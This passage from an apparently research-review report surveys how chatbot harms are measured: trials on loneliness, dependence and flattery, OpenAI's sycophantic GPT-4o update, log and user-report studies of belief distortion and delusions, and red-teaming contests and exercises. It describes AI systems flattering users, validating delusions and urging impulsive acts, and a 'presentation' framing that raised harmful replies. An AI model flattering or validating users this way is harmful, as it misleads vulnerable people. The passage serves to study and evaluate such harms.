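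These studies cannot show whether the gap has narrowed for real users. A model that asks better questions should elicit some of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out. It would not necessarily help people choose between a right suggestion and a wrong one, and that difficulty was at least as large a part of the problem. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involves people, but its AI agent helps them prepare for an appointment and does not ask them to decide how urgently they need care.

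### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

A single task cannot reveal harms that develop over many conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

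The differences between these groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people given personal topics finished 0.03 points higher than those who could discuss anything. The standard deviation at the start, a measure of how much people differed, was 0.77. Voice users finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a scale from 1 to 5. Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for time spent with the chatbot, which may have removed part of the voice's effect because voice users talked for longer.

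People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This does not show that heavy use caused the differences, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, and those going through a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

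The final analysis included 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people for reasons that included skipping the daily task for three days in a row. People who disliked the chatbot, or felt worse for using it, may have been especially likely to be missing from the results.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the daily conversations in this study had shifted people's preferences for discussing personal issues from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

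### Chatbots that seek friendship or flatter

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 UK adults to have conversations with an AI every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

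In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. A panel that rated one conversation with each version would have recommended the warmer ones without detecting this attachment.

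Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person would come to want it more while liking it less. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version to people who discussed politics with a colder one, the estimate was one in every 11. They call this measure the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but the pattern is only a possible sign of dependence.

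*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of chatbot flattery with 1,364 people. Participants who discussed personal problems with a chatbot that affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral chatbot. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

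This is much like harm C in the invented example, which users almost never report because they enjoy the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect an effect without any participant recognising it, by asking both groups the same questions about their social lives and comparing the averages. This is the main advantage of a trial over user reports for harms that people welcome or do not notice.

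### Taking the chatbot away

By 2026, chatbot use was so common that researchers could study its effects by having people stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

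Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks (p = 0.03), and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. That group also reported more in-person contact, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. General wellbeing and emotional state did not clearly change.

The effect is small and open to some doubt. Participants knew which group they were in. More of the two-week group finished (85.9%, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group), perhaps because they could earn an $80 bonus rather than $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% had complied fully.

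Other trials had less worrying results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 21-day trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trial had 183 participants, probably too few to detect an effect like the one Zhao and colleagues found. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app and found that users' sense of belonging rose but their negative moods did not change. A purpose-built app may have different effects from a general chatbot, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

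### Rare harms and small groups

Trials are good at measuring common effects, but they need much larger samples for rare ones. If a chatbot doubles the rate of a harmful event from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500 in each group. Logs from released products cover far more people, but they lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

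An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot made 2% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect that Zhao and colleagues could only just detect with 625 people. Researchers could analyze the affected group separately if they knew in advance who belonged to it, but they would seldom have enough people. Users who make up 2% of the population, like the dialect speakers in the invented example, would supply about 12 of the 600 responses in one of Bean and colleagues' groups.

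The people most at risk may never enter a trial. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. In medicine, researchers exclude patients to protect them. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which AMIE, an experimental diagnostic chatbot, interviewed 100 real patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had first checked that none of them needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

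Longer studies could reveal slower harms, but more participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later. That study was not a randomised trial, and a trial of the same length would also have to deal with model updates. If researchers kept one model running throughout, it would be out of date by the end, and if they let the company update it, they could not tell which version had caused the effect. Trials like Zhao and colleagues' partly avoid this problem because participants give up whatever models they currently use, but the results then apply to AI assistants in general and do not identify which model a developer should fix.

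## Observing released products: complaints, logs and incidents

The largest of these trials enrolled about 2,500 people, but a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. After release, people use a product in ways that no tester thought of, with their own health, money and relationships at stake. Some complain in public or report harm to a support group, while others leave evidence only in the company's logs.

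### How users tested Twitter's image cropping

Research on public complaints began before chatbots became widespread. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for the ways users notice, investigate and publicise harmful behaviour in software they use every day. They argue that professional auditors miss such behaviour when the auditors lack the relevant background, or when people use the product in unexpected ways. One team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in a program that captions images, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

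Their best-known case concerns Twitter, which began using an algorithm in 2018 to crop photos for previews. The algorithm estimated where people would look first and centred the crop there. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague to show that the call software had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the positions of the two faces.

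Other users then ran their own tests. One put photos of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

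Twitter's specialists had tested for this bias before release. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), they combined two faces in one image and recorded which face the algorithm favoured, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, the company ran a larger test. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people. The departure was 7% among women and 2% among men.

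The specialists asked the right question, but their test was probably too small. If the 4% means that the algorithm chose the white face 54% of the time, a test with 200 pairs had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would have needed about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance.

The users' evidence was weak for different reasons. A handful of pictures is too few to show a 54% preference, and a preview that favoured the Black person would have attracted little attention. The examples that spread therefore probably exaggerated the bias, but they led Twitter to measure it properly.

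Users were less successful at identifying gender bias. They had reported that the algorithm preferred men and sometimes cropped women to their chests, but the larger test found an 8% departure from equal treatment in favour of women. Only about three crops in 100 centred on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. Users also largely overlooked other groups. Collier (2021) reported in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* that the algorithm had learned to ignore people with white or grey hair, headscarves or wheelchairs. By then, Twitter's phone apps already showed standard-shaped photos in full.

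### Which complaints get attention

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) covers 11,323 tweets about the cropping algorithm from 10,160 people, 94% of whom posted only once. The researchers trained a classifier, which labeled about 10% of the tweets as evidence and 69% as mainly emotional reactions. Seven of the ten most frequent posters had a research or technical background. This "everyday" audit may therefore have depended on a few people with relevant skills, while thousands of others publicized the problem.

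The complaints with the strongest evidence do not always get the most publicity. Shen and colleagues describe business owners who accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise. The accusation led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful. Users of Booking.com showed that its scoring system never rated a hotel below 2.5 out of 10. Their finding got little attention, although the company eventually changed the system. A company that ranks problems by the number of complaints may overlook serious harm to a group that is small or has little influence.

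Like the conversations that users flagged in STAR's comparison, complaints also reveal little about harms that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

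| Check before release | What the company looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on prepared test sets, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who chatted with the model at length | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

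The expert testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, not clinicians or outside red teamers. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users.

A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good results. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

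The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used similar feedback to train the model. It had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used such ratings to help judge the result. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI believes the added reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

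By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault lasting a few days could reach far more people than any trial. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people this one had harmed.

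OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to test some updates early with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

This is the clearest known case of users approving of an update that made expert testers uneasy, but it doesn't show that experts can reliably detect sycophancy. None of the testers explicitly identified it, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease.

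Some users disapproved, and their feedback after release helped to expose the problem. Suppose that one user in 200 recognises flattery, as in the invented harm C. An A/B test with 1,000 people would include about five such users, whose objections would barely affect the average rating. Among 500 million people there would be 2.5 million, enough to produce many complaints.

### Conversations that users rate highly

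Anthropic's data suggest that users' approval of potentially harmful conversations extends beyond one faulty update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

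Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

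Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This pattern held in every subject area, so it does not arise simply because people like talking about relationships.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. In one group of conversations, users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The low ratings are unsurprising, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. But the contrast matters for anyone who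 relies on complaints, because a person who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Users who chose to give ratings may also differ from those who didn't.

Log studies also raise a privacy problem. Sharma and colleagues had software classify and summarise the conversations so that researchers did not need to read private messages. This let them study 1.5 million conversations but made errors harder to find. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not track whether a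 user's dependence grew from week to week. They think their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret taking Claude's advice never return to mention it.

### Simulated tests and real conversations in mental health

Logs can also show whether pre-release tests examined the right things. *Beyond Simulations* (January 2026) compares test results for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with 20,000 of its real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

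The researchers gave Ash and six general-purpose models 30 published prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and repeated each prompt 100 times. Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% to 52.0% for the other models. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, Ash's overall rate rose to 12.3%, and its rate for prompts about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. Two other published tests barely distinguished the models, because every model scored close to 100%.

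A language model flagged 800 real conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The remaining three, all about self-harm, counted as failures. They make up 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases, or about 0.4% of the 800 flagged conversations.

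| Three failures as a share of | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

The paper emphasises the lowest figure, 0.38%, which mainly reflects how seldom people mention self-harm. The highest figure shows how often Ash failed when it was the only safeguard left. Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved a risk, and Ash offered crisis resources in all of them. From this sample, the paper calculates that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations show how Ash responds to someone at risk, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

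In the tests, 6.2% of replies were harmful, and the failure rate in real conversations was far lower. This does not show that the tests exaggerated the danger, because the two rates measure different failures. The tests counted harmful information from the model without its safety classifier, while the audit of real conversations counted cases where the complete product did not provide crisis resources. The audit did not cover harmful advice about drugs or eating disorders. It also included only Ash, so it gives no evidence that Ash is safer in real use than the other six models.

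One user's messages are better evidence of what the tests missed. The user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not trigger, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. Direct questions about suicide cannot test for this ability.

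One of the three failures shows how users and experts can judge the same conversation differently. The user left positive feedback, saying that an urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. The clinicians still counted it as a failure because Ash had offered no crisis resources. Both judgements are reasonable, since the person could still have needed other help despite feeling better that morning.

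All these users had agreed to share their conversations for research. People who are ashamed of what they told a chatbot, or who distrust the company, may be less willing to share theirs.

### Reports from users and their families

Logs end when the conversation does, so they rarely show that someone lost a job or went to hospital. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 accounts of such consequences. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health, and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners.

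Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). Of these 102, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 beliefs about persecution, and 47 the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 accounts, 56.8% mentioned social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four accounts from relatives or others described a death by suicide.

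These percentages don't measure how common such harm is among chatbot users, because everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Nobody verified the accounts or any diagnosis. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the accounts, but it is the most widely used chatbot, with 900 million weekly users by early 2026. The raters' chance-corrected agreement on whether delusions were present was only 0.52, partly because many accounts were brief. A chatbot may have worsened an illness already developing, or the illness may have led the person to use the chatbot more. Morrin and colleagues present the study as an early warning, not as evidence of cause.

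The accounts are most useful for showing who notices this kind of harm. About 60% of the accounts from relatives and others described a loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise that something was wrong, compared with 22% of the first-hand accounts. The two sets describe different people, and relatives may have reported more severe cases. Still, a gap is to be expected, because people who have lost insight are unlikely to report it. In Sharma and colleagues' logs, too, most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement still held them when the conversation ended.

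Relatives and partners are valuable witnesses because they can compare a user's behaviour with how it was before, but most other methods leave them out. They can't rate or flag the conversation because they aren't users themselves, and they seldom take part in red teaming or trials. They are less likely to know what the chatbot wrote, and they can't report on someone who lives alone and has lost touch with them.

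Such reports also arrive late. Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, and Morrin and colleagues' analysis appeared in September 2026, a year or more later. The GPT-4o update fell within that period but may not explain the timing, because it lasted only a few days and chatbot use was growing anyway. People may also have been more likely to report recent events when the form opened in August.

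## Why evaluator pools stay narrow, and ways to widen them

Companies hear complaints from users and their families only after a product has done harm. These people could help test the product earlier, but interviews with red teamers suggest that companies seldom ask them.

### How companies choose their testers

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or do closely related work. The interviewees included company staff, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, nobody was older than 35, and only two were women.

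Few of the interviewees had used research about users to decide which harms to look for. One tried to ask the questions a user would ask, but the interviewees had no consistent idea of whom they were protecting. Their answers included teenagers, people easily taken in by false information, and the customers of one shopping site. One company put users on its red team, but chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers.

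Testing also came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before release. Fixing a serious fault at that stage can mean redoing expensive work, so managers may not welcome the finding. One red teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied a weather-forecasting system, and its superiors were furious and ordered the team to stop.

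Some red teamers could search only for harms that someone had already listed. A risk expert testing a government chatbot received 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people split a keyword list and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would pursue the least compliant.

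Red teamers often had little power to object. On one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another, all the red teamers were part-time interns. One of the two women said that managers had gradually moved the work of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained that it affected their private lives. Adding women to a red team does little to broaden its perspective if managers give them the most unpleasant work and no say in what to test.

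Ren and colleagues interviewed only 17 people and found some of them through earlier participants, so their study cannot show how common these practices are, even in China. But Singh and colleagues heard similar things about timing in 26 interviews for the US think tank Data & Society. Most practitioners said red teaming works best shortly before release, once other checks are complete. One team did it only for major releases because of the cost. Singh and colleagues point out that outside communities are easier to involve after release. A company that does all its red teaming before release is therefore likely to use people it can reach quickly and trust with an unfinished product.

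Practitioners also disagreed about who is qualified. One complained that companies now recruit testers "off the street" who know nothing about testing. Others valued people who know a profession or a culture, because specialists have blind spots of their own. According to Singh and colleagues, testers who know too little about a system do not know where to start, while those who know too much keep looking for familiar failures. Ren and colleagues' interviewees had seen the second problem in red teamers who worked closely with the developers. These red teamers knew how the developers had trained the model and tended to look for faults where the developers had already set up defences.

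### Open contests

The simplest way to widen the pool is to let anyone take part. The best-known example is the 2023 contest at DEF CON, where people could attack eight chatbots for two and a half days. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Participants sent over 165,000 messages, an average of about 74 each, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

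ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that one of the competition's main findings was that the chatbots of the time were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules. But if participants had spread out evenly, each pairing of chatbot and topic would have had only about 100 conversations. By the 3/n rule, 100 failed attacks would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 3%.

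Kennedy and colleagues recruited red teamers for an October 2024 contest at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. ARIA's open call gave them a wider pool of candidates, but they chose only from its 30 highest scorers. Two teams attacked office software that four companies had submitted, including tools that made videos from text or answered questions about documents. The organisers gave the teams six categories of risk from a NIST list and also asked whether the list was useful.

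Kennedy and colleagues write that this produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, but it also selected for people who were good at scoring points. Someone who knew a great deal about discrimination but was mediocre at extracting television spoilers would not have qualified. Ranking volunteers by the number of failures they elicit ignores their ability to recognise harms that nobody has assigned points to.

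The teams, about 40 people in all, found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The organisers never released the results, reportedly for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirmed that the team's report remained unpublished in January 2025 and noted that the US government changed hands that month. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 139 involved social harms, or whether the participants' varied backgrounds made any difference.

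### Nine countries and their own stereotypes

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, recruited differently, by asking research institutes in nine Asian countries to find experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 of these experts tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, for cultural bias. Humane Intelligence helped run the exercise, as it had with ARIA and CAMLIS.

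The experts helped decide what to test. In two online workshops beforehand, they gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted for the three kinds that concerned them most. Indian participants put caste first, although the American benchmark IMDA used as a starting point has no category for it. South Koreans chose physical appearance as one of their three. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country mostly works against the young.

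IMDA told participants to write like ordinary users. Its example of a "wrong" prompt was a request for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable, and its example of a "right" one was a manager's question about whether to keep a new employee who might soon be pregnant. The exercise therefore combined the aim of red teaming with requests that a field tester might make.

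Participants flagged replies they considered biased, and annotators decided which flags to accept. IMDA then ran a 12-day online version in December with 308 people from seven countries.

| Part of the exercise | Replies flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

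These shares measure how often an annotator agreed with the participant who flagged a reply. They are not failure rates, because they leave out the replies that participants did not flag.

IMDA treats the higher share in regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautions that the participants' language skills affected the share. The judges also differed, since staff connected with IMDA assessed the English replies and an annotator from each country assessed those in its own language. Local annotators may have recognised more bias or been more willing to accept their compatriots' complaints. Having the same bilingual people judge both sets would have shown how much of the gap came from the models.

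Of the accepted in-person cases, 86.1% took a single prompt. IMDA had encouraged this by awarding three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. Still, these cases show that a short and fairly innocent request could be enough.

One Singaporean asked a chatbot for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told it to choose suitable names. The chatbot called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean reader sees a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay man, each with a vice that local prejudice assigns to his group, while someone from elsewhere may see only three names. The example shows how local knowledge helps people recognise stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence of the model's bias, since almost any choice of three ethnically distinct names would have linked each group to a crime.

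IMDA acknowledges a similar problem with prompts that asked which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime and allowed no other answer. The chatbot may have picked whichever group was named first. Testers could check this by reversing the order.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. IMDA struggled to find people who knew each language and culture well enough, and some annotators ran short of time. Many disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one disputed case, the chatbot suggested only cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged the reply as exclusionary, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

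### A tool for ordinary users

Ordinary users often sense that something is wrong with an output but, unlike experts, cannot explain why, which makes their reports hard for developers to use. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website designed to help users report harms from image generators. It shows the results of two prompts side by side, gives worked examples of harmful results, and lists the subjects other users have already covered. The report form has fields for what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected result would look like.

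Before building it, the researchers watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for harmful images. The participants were recruited through the local-ad sites Craigslist and Nextdoor, and ten had never used an image generator. Nearly all of them drew on their own lives only after the researchers told them to. They then found more to comment on, for example in pictures of places where they had lived or jobs they knew. Recruiting people with varied experience may therefore achieve little unless the instructions ask them to use it.

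In the main study, 45 students at an American university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then discuss their findings online for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside pictures of "Indian people" that were visibly better in quality. The clinician teams that tested ChatGPT had also needed comparisons to detect racial bias in treatment plans.

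The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these problems the students would have found with an ordinary image generator. Students who looked at more worked examples filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted direct variations on the examples.

Showing the students neglected subjects also did little to widen the range they covered. Twelve of the 45 said the display had nudged them towards such subjects, but race and gender made up 69% of the labels for affected groups. No report combined disability with education, or income with age.

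Deng and colleagues then asked 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found a result harmful. For a few reports, most checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A majority vote on a picture hides a minority's objection in the same way.

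The tool's main test was also with students, who are easy for university researchers to recruit. Deng and colleagues chose them deliberately, to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version. This was considerate, but the test doesn't show whether the tool helps the people it is meant for.

### Working with affected communities

A community partnership, such as Microsoft's work with disabled people on *DisaBench*, starts with the people a product may harm and involves them for longer than a contest does. Participants can report that the organisers are looking for the wrong thing, which is almost impossible in a contest with fixed rules.

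One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a therapy chatbot, described how users can correct experts. Psychologists had advised on the design, and there was nothing wrong with their standard questionnaires. But users felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and long questionnaires made some users anxious, so the team shortened them. The team also worked with counselling centres so that a counsellor could follow up when someone testing the chatbot showed signs of distress.

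Partnerships are expensive because they require meetings, translators and people the community trusts. They can also exhaust the few people companies know how to contact. One practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues said that civil society groups, especially those working on online violence against women, repeatedly end up testing these systems. An academic who had red teamed for several companies found the work rewarding but noted that it is temporary and without benefits, which matters more to someone with no university salary. The work may also cause psychological harm to members of a targeted group.

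### Bounties and flaw reports

A company can also let people choose their own tests and reward them for what they find. Software companies once tended to threaten hackers who reported security holes, but by the early 2010s Google, Facebook and others were paying them through bug bounties. Bias bounties similarly reward people for finding unfair behaviour. Twitter launched its first in 2021, inviting people to find harmful biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI later ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's bad answers.

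Bounties cost a company little because it pays only for successes, and participants do the rest of the work unpaid. The students who used WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for each report they filed, and a bounty would not have paid them for the prompts that produced no report. People with a secure income and statistical training can most easily take that risk. Researchers, rather than ordinary users, exposed the bias of Twitter's cropping algorithm against older and disabled people.

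A prize also favours harms that a contestant can prove to a judge. It is much easier to measure how often an algorithm crops out a wheelchair than to prove that a chatbot's tone discouraged someone from seeking help.

A flaw-reporting channel stays open after the contest ends. Computer security usually uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and goes public later. Singh and colleagues think this suits AI because it gives both sides time to argue about whether a behaviour is harmful. The two sides will quickly agree that a chatbot caused harm if it revealed someone's phone number, but they may never agree on whether its account of a religious dispute was fair.

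A useful flaw report has to describe a pattern, since a single screenshot proves little. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that a later DEF CON contest stopped rewarding one-off tricks and asked for major flaws in a language model instead. Reports of major flaws give developers better evidence, but they are harder for people without technical skills to produce, which narrows the pool again. WeAudit's form suggests a compromise in which the user describes the harm and somebody else tests how often it occurs.

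Language is another barrier. IMDA recommends that developers let users report problems in several languages. Otherwise, a Thai speaker who gets an insulting answer in Thai may have to explain the insult in English. Outsiders who test a system without permission may also fear legal action, so Deng and colleagues call for a "safe harbor" to protect them.

### The methods compared

| Method | Who takes part | Instruction | Stage | Harms it is best placed to find |
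|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest (DEF CON, CAMLIS) | Volunteers, many with technical skills | Break the system for points | Working system, often already released | Guardrail failures that one person can demonstrate quickly |
| Regional exercise (Singapore) | Local experts, then online participants | Find bias with ordinary-looking requests | Released models | Stereotypes that depend on a language or culture |
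| Guided auditing (WeAudit) | Users; students in the main study | Compare results and explain any harm | Any working version | Bias that shows only in comparison |
| Community partnership | People from an affected group | Help to define the harms, then test or judge | From design onwards | Exclusion, and advice that ignores a group's circumstances |
| Bias bounty | Anyone, but often researchers | Prove a bias of your choice | Usually after release | Bias that a contestant can measure |
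| Flaw-reporting channel | Anyone who notices a problem | None | After release | Faults in real use that users recognise |

These exercises tested different systems, so the last column reflects how each method works more than any measured result. Most of the methods are badly suited to harms that develop slowly. Singapore's exercise allowed at most three prompts per attempt, and WeAudit's students had 40 minutes, which is too short for anyone to become dependent on a chatbot. A partnership could last long enough for people to notice dependence, and a reporting channel could receive reports of it, but only if somebody recognised it.

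### Objections to widening the pool

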